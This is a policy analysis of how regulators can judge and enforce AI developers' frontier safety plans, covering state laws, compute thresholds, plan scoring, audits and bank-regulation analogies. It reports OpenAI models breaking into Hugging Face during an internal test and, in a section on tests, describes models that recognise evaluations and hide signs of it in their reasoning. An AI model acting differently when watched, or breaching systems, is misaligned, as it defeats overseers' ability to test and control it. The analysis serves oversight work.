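Companies listed on American stock exchanges must tell investors about material risks, and must report a cyberattack on their own systems within four business days of deciding it is material. A company preparing to list its shares, as Anthropic is, must file a prospectus. Its directors can be personally liable for false statements in the prospectus, so they have a strong reason to check the company's safety claims.

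Documents such as prospectuses describe risks to shareholders, so they are a poor substitute for a risk plan. The danger that a model could help someone build a weapon may appear only as a general warning about lawsuits and reputation. These documents are more useful for checking a company's risk plan. If a prospectus warns that the company may be unable to control its models, but the risk plan describes the same danger as well managed, an official should ask why the two differ.

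### The conditions for OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a charity, which later set up a business under its control. To turn that business into a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against a stated public purpose, OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object. State attorneys general supervise charities and their assets, and these two used that role to obtain safety commitments.

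Under the terms announced in October 2025, the charity can appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The charity's safety and security committee oversees the company's safety practices and can order further safeguards, up to stopping a release. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but may observe its meetings. The charity must give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

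An official now knows which committee should have reviewed a risky release and can ask for the committee's records, though none of this requires OpenAI to publish more of its risk plan. This approach would be hard to repeat with Google or Meta, since no charity controls either company and they don't need such approval to reorganise.

### What must be public and what may stay confidential

In California and New York, the public can read the framework, the reasons for any material change to it, and summaries of the risk assessments for each new frontier model. Reports on incidents and internal use go only to the government, and both states exempt them from public-records requests. From 2028, New York's office will publish combined, anonymous information about incidents once a year.

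Companies can also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The redaction clauses do not require them to hand over that version, so an attorney general would probably need a subpoena to see it.

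Redaction can remove much of the important evidence from an outside review of an AI company. The evaluation group METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to disclose whether they depended on redacted material. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

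States could require the same of every redacted plan. The public needs to know which dangers a company tests for, what result would delay a release, who makes that decision and whether the company has missed its own deadlines. It does not need the questions from a bioweapons test or the layout of a security system. The regulator should see everything that supports the company's conclusions, unredacted, because a document's value to competitors does not justify withholding it from the state.

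Some companies publish more than the law requires. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. These figures would help officials compare developers only if the others also published them and calculated them the same way.

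### Models below the 10²⁶ threshold

The state laws are based on the assumption that the most dangerous models take the most computing power to train. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes reinforcement learning, which California and New York also count, according to a company clarification cited in a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

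Anthropic has not escaped these laws altogether. "Most" suggests that at least one model exceeded the threshold, and a single one is enough to make a company a frontier developer. The definition covers any company that "has trained" such a model and sets no date on which that status ends. But most of the duties apply only to the frontier models themselves:

| Duty | Model above 10²⁶ | Same company's model below 10²⁶ |
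|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a risk plan | The plan must cover it | The plan may leave it out |
| Publish a report at release | Required | Not required |
| Send summaries of internal-use risks | Required | Not required |
| Report critical safety incidents | Required | Optional; California encourages it |
| Tell the truth about following the risk plan | Required | Probably required if the plan covers the model |
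| File an ownership statement in New York | Required | Not required for this model alone |

Under the provision in the fifth row, a large developer must comply with its own framework and must not make misleading statements about doing so. If Anthropic's framework covers all its models, an attorney general could argue that breaking a promise about a smaller one is a violation. Anthropic could reply that the law only concerns a framework for frontier models, and no court has settled the point. A company could avoid the argument by narrowing its framework.

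A model below the threshold can also become a frontier model through updates. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning. The total is 9 × 10²⁵, just under the threshold. If the next version builds on that model with 2 × 10²⁵ more, its total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the full set of duties applies. A new model trained from scratch with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would be exempt even if it were more capable.

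The EU duties would still apply to many of these models, since the EU presumes that any model that used more than 10²⁵ operations carries systemic risk. A model that used "considerably less" than 10²⁶, as Anthropic says many of its models did, may also fall below the EU threshold, in which case the duties would apply only if the Commission designated it.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argues that the 10²⁶ threshold also left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). A lower threshold might not have changed this, because the California and New York definitions generally count an incident only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic damage. The exception is when a model deceives its own developer to get around its controls in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk. A break-in that only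 exposed test answers might not qualify. The EU code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, which doesn't require deaths or billion-dollar losses, fits the case better.

### Choosing a better threshold

Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the state threshold to 10²⁵ operations, McCandlish says, and it expects the change to affect it more than most of its rivals. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects that the lower threshold would burden smaller companies and help richer ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the proposed threshold about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ operations associated with leading models. Anthropic's figures, published four days after Sacks spoke, suggest that this greatly overstates the gap for at least one leading developer. Sacks's concern about cost is reasonable,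 but a revenue threshold already shields small companies from the most demanding duties.

A lower computing threshold would cover many more models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶. Many of the models above the lower threshold would be far behind the frontier by then. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) therefore treats computing power as a first filter for choosing which models regulators examine more closely, and recommends updating the threshold and adding other measures.

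Test results are the most direct of those measures, but a company has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law covers it. Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, is easier to compare over time. However, Kaplan points out that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, where models learn much of what makes them useful for science and coding. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should instead cover companies that spend a very large amount on AI research, whatever the size of each model. That would suit a risk plan, since much of the plan concerns how the whole company works.

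The best practical rule may combine these criteria. It would cover any company that had high revenue or research spending and had trained at least one model using more than 10²⁵ operations. The company's plan would have to cover every model it considers near the frontier, and a regulator could add others. California's legislature would have to make this change itself, because it replaced the attorney general's proposed power to adjust the definition of a covered developer with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape the state's policy for years.

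A breakup could open another gap in coverage. Suppose a court moved one of OpenAI's models into a new, independent company. The new company would not have trained the model, so it might not be a frontier developer until it started a large training run of its own. It might also avoid the duties of a large developer because it would have no revenue from the previous calendar year. An official who asks for a breakup should therefore ask the court to make every successor company adopt the old company's risk plan and reporting duties from the first day.

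## Judging the plans and tracking whether companies follow them

A risk plan can meet every legal requirement and still be too vague to hold the company to anything. An official reviewing the plan has to judge whether following it would limit the risk, and then check for years whether the company follows it.

### Six questions about the document

1. Are the danger thresholds specific? Two people looking at the same test results should agree on whether a model has crossed the line. "Raises biological risk" is too vague. "Helps someone with a science degree to make a known weapon" is better, although someone still has to decide how much help counts.
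2. Could the tests detect the danger? An exam on virology shows what a model knows, but not whether it could guide a beginner through laboratory work. Testers should also give the model the tools and time that an attacker would.
3. Are the safeguards tied to the thresholds? The plan should name the safeguards that must be in place before the company goes ahead, and how well they must work.
4. Does the plan cover use inside the company? Staff may work with a new model long before the public sees it, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing their models.
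5. Who can stop a release? The plan should name a person or body, preferably one that loses nothing when a release is late.
6. Who outside the company can check? Outsiders need access to the evidence and the freedom to publish what they conclude.

### How two plans compare

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. The version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* cited here dates from April 2025, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was preparing a new one.

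| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Four: known biological or chemical weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research | Two levels, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement |
| Tests | No fixed list; the company argues its case in a Risk Report every three to six months | Automated tests, then closer study by experts |
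| Safeguards | A fixed minimum for weapons, but mostly a list of projects for automated research | Required before release at High, and during development as well at Critical |
| Internal use | Risk Reports cover internal models that pose much greater risks than earlier ones | Covers the risk of misbehaviour by models that staff use |
| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, with further approval in some cases | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group |
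| Outside checks | A yearly review of procedure; a full review only in some cases | At the company's discretion |

Anthropic's most precise threshold is for automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the pace of progress, so that two years' progress takes one. If more computing power and better methods each normally improve models threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold (3 × 3). At double the pace, it would be 81-fold (9 × 9). An outsider with the data could check that figure.

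Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, a surprising gap after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI has one, and its *Path to Astra* explains that a model is Critical if, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI also ties its safeguards to its thresholds more firmly. Under *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI cannot release a model that reaches the High threshold until the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The word "sufficiently" weakens this requirement. A critique published online, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argues that the plan isn't much of a commitment because it sets no level of assurance for the safeguards.

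Anthropic sets out what it thinks the whole industry should do at each threshold, but says it cannot commit to doing all of it alone. It promises to delay a model that can automate research only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. An official would find it hard to show that Anthropic had broken this promise, because the promise depends on what the company believes about its rivals.

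In both plans, the people who run the company normally make the final decision. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models create much of the same risk anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of its directors, must approve the Risk Report. At OpenAI, the charity's safety committee can stop a release, but that power comes from the 2025 restructuring.

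Anthropic must commission a full outside review only when a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public report leaves out too much for readers to judge it. The reviewer then sees almost everything and has 30 days to comment publicly. The trust can also ask for a review at other times.

Each company also has a separate document for legal purposes. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit California's law and the EU code, and Anthropic addresses California's definitions outside its main plan. A promise that appears only in the voluntary plan may be harder to enforce, so an official should check which document contains a promise before relying on it.

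### Scoring a plan

Scores make plans easier to compare, as long as the scorer doesn't rely on the average. An official could give each answer a score from 0 to 4:

- 0: the plan leaves the subject out
- 1: it mentions the subject without any commitment
- 2: it makes a commitment with large exceptions
- 3: it makes a firm commitment that an outsider could check
- 4: an outsider has checked it and found that it works.

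Suppose an invented company gets these scores:

| Question | Score |
|---|---|
| Specific thresholds | 3 |
| Tests that can detect the danger | 3 |
| Safeguards tied to thresholds | 2 |
| Use inside the company | 0 |
| Power to stop a release | 3 |
| Outside checks | 1 |
| Total | 12 out of 24 |

The average is 50 per cent, the same as for a plan that scores 2 on every question. But this plan should fail, because the company could let a dangerous model work on its own systems for months before any part of the plan applied. The plan's good release thresholds would not help if the model escaped or someone stole it during that time.

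The simplest rule is that a zero on any question fails the plan, whatever the average. A stricter regulator could require at least 2 on every question, and the company would then also have to improve its outside checks. Two people should score each plan separately and compare their reasons, because the difference between a 2 and a 3 is often a matter of judgement.

### Published ratings

Outside organisations have already rated many of these companies. The most recent broad rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts grade each company from A to F in each domain, weighting the indicators as they see fit, and the index averages their grades.

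SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates only how companies manage risk. It looks at how they identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they decide who is responsible. The table shows its July 2025 scores alongside three of the newer grades.

| Company | Overall grade, 2026 | Safety frameworks, 2026 | Governance, 2026 | SaferAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B | 35% |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | 33% |
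| Google DeepMind | C | C | C− | 20% |
| Meta | D+ | C− | D+ | 22% |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | F | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− | – |
| xAI | F | D | F | 18% |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | – |
| Mistral | F | F | F | – |

The grade for safety frameworks is the most useful for judging a plan, because the overall grade also covers matters such as watermarks, privacy and military work. Companies also earn credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. The experts' individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell how much they disagreed.

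The index also goes out of date quickly. It ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, but its evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. As eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out, the scores do not certify how safely any model performs in use.

The written comments are often more helpful than the grades because an official can raise them directly with the companies. For example, the Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group. The Institute also could not determine which body at Google DeepMind can halt a release independently of the executives.

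SaferAI's scores are older still, and Anthropic has since rewritten its plan. The *AI Safety Index* uses SaferAI's four headings in its frameworks domain, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than if their methods were different.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores companies on 100 questions about what they disclose, including their training data, computing power and the effects of their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, partly because the researchers added harder questions and new companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The index measures openness, so a company can score well even if its model is dangerous. IBM's score is also weak evidence about severe risk, because its models are well behind the frontier.

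### Keeping a record

To find out whether a company follows its plan, an official needs a record that the company can't edit. It should contain:

- a dated copy of every version of the plan
- each change, with the old and new wording side by side
- every report the company promised, with the date it was due and the date it appeared
- incidents, including how the company found out and when it told the authorities
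- audit findings, and what the company did about them
- disclosures by staff, in a separate file with restricted access.

Anthropic (2026) makes part of the tracking easy by posting dated versions of its plan with the changes marked. It issued five versions between February and July 2026. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) also archives former safety goals, with the dates set for them. Officials should still save copies, since a company can take down its archive.

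The record is most useful when it sets each promise beside the result:

| Promise | What happened | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026: by January 2027, become better at finding ways round its biological and chemical weapons safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them | It compared its automated system with outsiders' findings from April to September and announced success in October | Kept early, on the company's own assessment |
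| Anthropic: publish a Risk Report every three to six months | It published one in August 2026 | Another due by February 2027 |
| xAI, February 2025: publish a final risk plan within three months | It published the plan in August 2025 | Kept late |
| OpenAI, April 2025: protect a Critical model during development as well as before release | It rated its Astra model Critical in September 2026 and announced stronger safeguards | Needs an outside check |

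Dates alone aren't enough, as the first and last entries show. Anthropic decided for itself that it had met its goal, so an official should ask for the comparison it used to decide that. For Astra, the official needs to know when the safeguards began to work and whether the model already had dangerous abilities by then.

A change to a plan deserves the closest attention when a new model is about to trigger the old rule. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the group of insiders it had to protect its model weights from. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under those security rules. The change may have been sensible, because it is very hard to stop a trusted engineer from stealing something they use every day. But the timing gives an official good reason to ask whether Anthropic could have met the old standard.

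Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. An updated threshold may be stricter, looser or just clearer. To find out which, the official can apply both versions to the company's newest model. If the model crosses only the old threshold, the company has loosened its plan in a way that affects that model.

### Whether companies kept their earlier promises

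Companies made two sets of public promises before any of the state laws existed. In 2023, leading developers promised the White House, among other things, to allow outside testing, protect their model weights and share information about risks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. They did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero.

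A company that protects its weights well but publishes nothing about it also gets zero, so these scores do not prove that 11 companies had poor security. The study shows that the public had no way of knowing whether they did, which is a failing in itself when the promise is public.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to publish risk plans by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised to set risk thresholds and not to develop or release any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. Other companies joined later. METR counted 12 companies with published plans by the end of 2025. Mistral and Z.ai signed in Seoul, but the *AI Safety Index* found in 2026 that neither had published a full plan.

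Google did publish one, but in March 2025 it let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before it released any safety report on the model. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, while Google maintained it was keeping them. Such disputes arise partly because companies call early versions "experimental" or "previews". An official can avoid them by recording the first day the public could use a model, whatever the company called it.

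### How the plans have changed since 2025

The most important changes are to companies' commitments to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the *AI Safety Index*'s finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped theirs.

Anthropic's change to its plan is the best documented. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old plan required the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The February 2026 version made that duty depend on what its rivals were doing. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the world could become less safe.

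The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. The employee also concedes that people could easily have gotten the impression that Anthropic was committing to pause even if other companies did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* criticized the retreat across the industry as a "moving goalpost".

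Anthropic's argument is plausible, and the race model offers some support for it. But a promise gives the public little protection if the company withdraws it when competition becomes difficult, because that is when the company is most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic also acknowledged in its plan that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. An official could ask the company to state in advance what evidence about a rival would justify going ahead, and to file that statement with the regulator.

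OpenAI narrowed its plan in April 2025. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reports that the new version no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI preferred to handle it through its rules for users and monitoring for misuse. The revision also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

Another rewrite began after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the break-in and early evidence that Astra might be Critical as reasons for stronger safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, says the new monitoring takes about 20 per cent extra computing power. Officials can use a figure like this to check in later years whether the company is still devoting that much computing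 power to monitoring.

OpenAI also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Both companies slowed down after weakening their promises to do so. These pauses count in their favour, but each company decides when to pause and resume. The record should include what each company says must happen before it resumes.

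Changes in staff can weaken a plan even if its text stays the same. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had divided its Preparedness team's work among other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its leaders for each type of risk all reported to the head of safety. The article also recounts that OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to its Superalignment team in 2023 and dissolved that team the following year. An official can ask each company every year how many people carry out the plan, who leads them and how much computing power they receive.

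### What staff disclose

Employees may know that a company skipped a test or ignored a warning long before an outsider could find out, but they risk their jobs by telling anyone.

In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that they then published a letter to the company's safety oversight groups. They feared that how OpenAI had talked about the dismissals would discourage others from raising safety concerns. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety above its near-term interests.

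OpenAI replied that an investigation had found the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not explain what the researchers had shared.

Both sides may be partly right, since someone can break a confidentiality rule to make a product safer. To judge the case, an official would need to see the policy, the messages to METR and the instructions OpenAI had given its staff about working with METR. It would also help to know how the company had treated other employees who shared similar material.

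The dispute points to a gap in California's law. SB 53 protects employees who work on the most serious risks when they report a grave danger or a violation to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It doesn't list private evaluators such as METR. A legislature that relies on outside evaluators could extend the protection to employees who give them information in good faith.

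Company policies on reporting breaches also vary. Anthropic promises that staff can report breaches of its plan anonymously and without retaliation, and that any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer will go to a board member. The Future of Life Institute considered Meta's written policy reasonable but found that Meta had undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company. An official should therefore ask how many reports staff made, what the company did about each, and whether the people who made them still work there.

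Other disclosures are too general to prove that a company broke its plan, but they help officials decide where to look. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that David Robinson left OpenAI's safety team in October with an essay arguing that the company took too little care as it rushed between launches. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios about doubts over whether future models could be released safely.

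An official who receives a specific disclosure should look for a document that would exist if the claim were true, such as a test log or the minutes of a release decision. The official should ask the company for a wide range of documents, because a narrow request could reveal who made the disclosure.

### Who audits the companies

Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. Until then, the companies mostly decide who examines them and what the examiners see.

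An audit can check procedure or substance. Anthropic's yearly review covers procedure, so the reviewer checks whether the company wrote its reports on time and whether the right people approved them. A company could pass even if those people had approved a dangerous model. In a review of substance, the reviewer judges whether the evidence supported the decision, which takes more expertise and much more access. An official needs both kinds of audit, and should find out which kind a company passed when it announces that it has passed one.

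An auditor is less likely to be frank if it depends on the company. Anthropic's rules for full reviews exclude organisations with a financial interest in the company and reviewers with close personal ties to its staff. The rules also discourage hiring a team whose income depends entirely on AI developers. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve the choice of reviewer, according to Anthropic's published change log.

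OpenAI began a pilot in November with assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce working inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes, publication and cooling-off periods, which normally stop people from moving straight between an auditor and the company it audits.

Both arrangements are still voluntary. Assessors may soften their conclusions without being asked, because a company may not invite them back after a harsh report. A legislature could reduce this pressure by requiring the company to pay for the audit and a regulator to approve the auditor's appointment and any dismissal. The auditor would serve for a fixed term, send the regulator an unredacted report and do no other paid work for the company. American law similarly bars financial auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the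 listed companies they audit.

The main difficulty is that few organisations have the skills to audit AI companies, and most of those that do already work with them. Excluding everyone with past ties might leave nobody qualified. A workable compromise would be to let these organisations do audits if they disclose their past work, but never let them audit tests they designed or ran.

### When models suspect a test

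Even a fully independent auditor has to rely partly on tests, and a model may behave differently if it infers that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception could appear harmless during a test but act differently after release. Testers look for signs of this in the reasoning that models write out as they work, but companies decide whether to share that reasoning, and more capable models may be better at leaving such signs out.

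The problem seems to be getting worse. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. Anthropic's August Risk Report also lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

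A good test result is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it used to be, though a bad one is still strong evidence of danger. An official should ask how often the model appeared to suspect it was being tested, and whether the company found the same behaviour in records of the model's ordinary work. A plan that allows a release based on good test results alone should score no more than 1 on the second of the six questions.

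## What regulators can do when a plan falls short

When a company's risk plan is inadequate, the American state laws offer only fines. California's maximum is $1 million, which OpenAI took in about every forty minutes in 2025. The EU's AI Act is stronger, because the European Commission can tell a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a provider that refuses. US banking law goes further still, because regulators who reject a bank's plan can eventually make the bank sell part of its business.

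### How US regulators judge a living will

Section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, requires the largest banks to write resolution plans, or living wills. Each plan explains how the bank could go through bankruptcy without seriously damaging the rest of the financial system. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) judge each plan. *Financial Company Bankruptcies* (2025), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the first three steps below. The other two come from the regulation itself, *Failure to cure deficiencies on resubmission of a resolution plan* (eCFR).

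1. The bank files a plan, every two or three years depending on its size and the risk it poses.
2. The agencies look for weaknesses. A "deficiency" could make the plan unworkable, while a "shortcoming" only raises doubts about it. A weakness counts as a deficiency only if both agencies agree.
3. The bank normally has 90 days to fix a deficiency. Shortcomings can wait until the next plan.
4. If the revised plan is late or still inadequate, the agencies can require the bank to hold more capital or more cash-like assets, or restrict its growth, activities or operations. The restrictions end when the bank files an adequate plan.
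5. If the bank has not done so within two years, the agencies can order it to sell particular assets or operations. They must first find that the sale is necessary for an orderly bankruptcy, so they cannot order one simply as a punishment.

The strongest action the agencies have taken so far was against Wells Fargo. In April 2016 they jointly rejected the plans that five of the eight most important US banks had filed the year before: Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley avoided this because only one agency rejected each of their plans. Four of the five banks fixed their deficiencies by the October deadline, but Wells Fargo fixed only one of its three. In December the agencies barred it from setting up international banking units and from acquiring non-bank businesses. They also threatened to cap the size of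 its existing non-bank businesses. They accepted its revised plan in April 2017 and lifted the restrictions, which had lasted about four months.

The agencies have never ordered a divestiture under section 165(d). GAO counts 20 deficiencies in the plans filed from 2013 to 2023, including 18 in the five rejected plans and two in a foreign bank's 2021 plan. Banks generally fixed their weaknesses on time.

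The threat of tougher measures may explain why the banks complied so quickly. The plans may also have become easier to pass, since 86 per cent of all the weaknesses were in plans from 2013 to 2015. Officials told GAO that the plans had matured. Whether they had is hard to check, because a living will is really tested only when a bank fails. GAO had earlier reported that it was uncertain whether the largest companies' plans would work, partly because none had used its plan to go through bankruptcy.

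Some regulators now want to do less of this. Jonathan Gould, who heads the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another bank regulator, suggested in January 2026 that the government consider cutting the framework back substantially, according to Dodd Frank Update. He also complained that a related set of plans gives the FDIC a "backdoor" for influencing how banks organise their ordinary business, according to the consultancy Patomak's summary of his speech in *Resolution Planning Faces Regulatory Uncertainty*. An AI regulator with the power to reject risk plans could gain the same kind of influence without any legislature having voted for it.

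### What the 2023 bank failures showed

Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank failed between March and May 2023, and section 165(d) had not required any of them to file a plan. Signature and First Republic had no holding company, the kind of parent company the requirement covers. Silicon Valley Bank's holding company had a little over $200 billion in assets, but Congress had raised the general threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion in 2018, according to a regulatory notice on govinfo. The Federal Reserve could have applied the requirement to companies above $100 billion, but had not applied it to this one.

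Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew $42 billion in one day. The government used an emergency exception to protect all deposits at that bank and Signature, and the FDIC later sold First Republic to JPMorgan Chase, already the largest bank in the country. Swiss authorities had a resolution plan ready for Credit Suisse but instead arranged for UBS, its biggest domestic rival, to buy it.

An AI regulator could make both mistakes. A threshold can leave out the company that causes the next crisis, as the 10²⁶ threshold leaves out some leading models. And if a frontier developer collapses, officials may be tempted to let the nearest large rival take over its models, which would leave the industry more concentrated.

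### Applying the timetable to an AI developer

Suppose a frontier developer files its risk plan in January 2027 and releases a new leading model every four months, while its regulator works at the pace the bank regulators did.

| Step | The banks | The developer | New models since filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company files its plan | July 2015 | January 2027 | 0 |
| Regulators reject it | April 2016 | October 2027 | 2 |
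| Revised plan is due | October 2016 | April 2028 | 3 |
| Restrictions begin | December 2016 | June 2028 | 4 |
| Divestiture becomes possible | December 2018 | June 2030 | 10 |

The restrictions would begin four models too late. Making the plan cover the whole company would partly solve this, because a new model wouldn't restart the process. A regulator could also allow 30 days for the review and 30 for the corrections, but only if its staff already knew the company well. Auditors working inside the company would help them gain that knowledge.

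Shorter deadlines wouldn't be enough. A bad living will does no harm unless the bank fails, but a bad risk plan may cover a model that millions of people are already using. An AI regulator therefore needs a way to stop a dangerous model while the company rewrites its plan.

Restrictions on growth would transfer fairly well from banks to AI developers, and they can be a heavy sanction. In 2018 the Federal Reserve used separate powers to stop Wells Fargo from growing beyond its existing size, after staff had opened accounts without customers' permission. That cap lasted until 2025. The closest equivalent for an AI developer is a cap on the computing power it can use for training, but this cap would weaken over time. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability halves every eight months, after two years the company could train a model within the cap that would originally have needed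 eight times as much computing power.

Of the remedies used on banks, divestiture is the least suited to AI companies. A bank that sells a business becomes smaller and simpler, so it is easier to wind down. But if OpenAI sold ChatGPT, it would still have the same models. A sale would reduce the danger only if ownership had caused the problem, for example if a parent company kept overruling a developer's safety staff to meet its own sales targets.

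### Bills to block dangerous models

Several proposals in Congress would give the government power to stop a model. They differ mainly in who decides and how much danger the government must prove.

The Senate draft that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September 2026 would let a company challenge a block on its model in federal court, as Stan reports. The senators also discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). That power would let an official act on a weak plan before any particular model looked dangerous. The negotiations had stalled by the end of the month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

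Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would make it much harder to block a model. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The harm would also have to reach California's threshold of more than 50 serious casualties or $1 billion of damage, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

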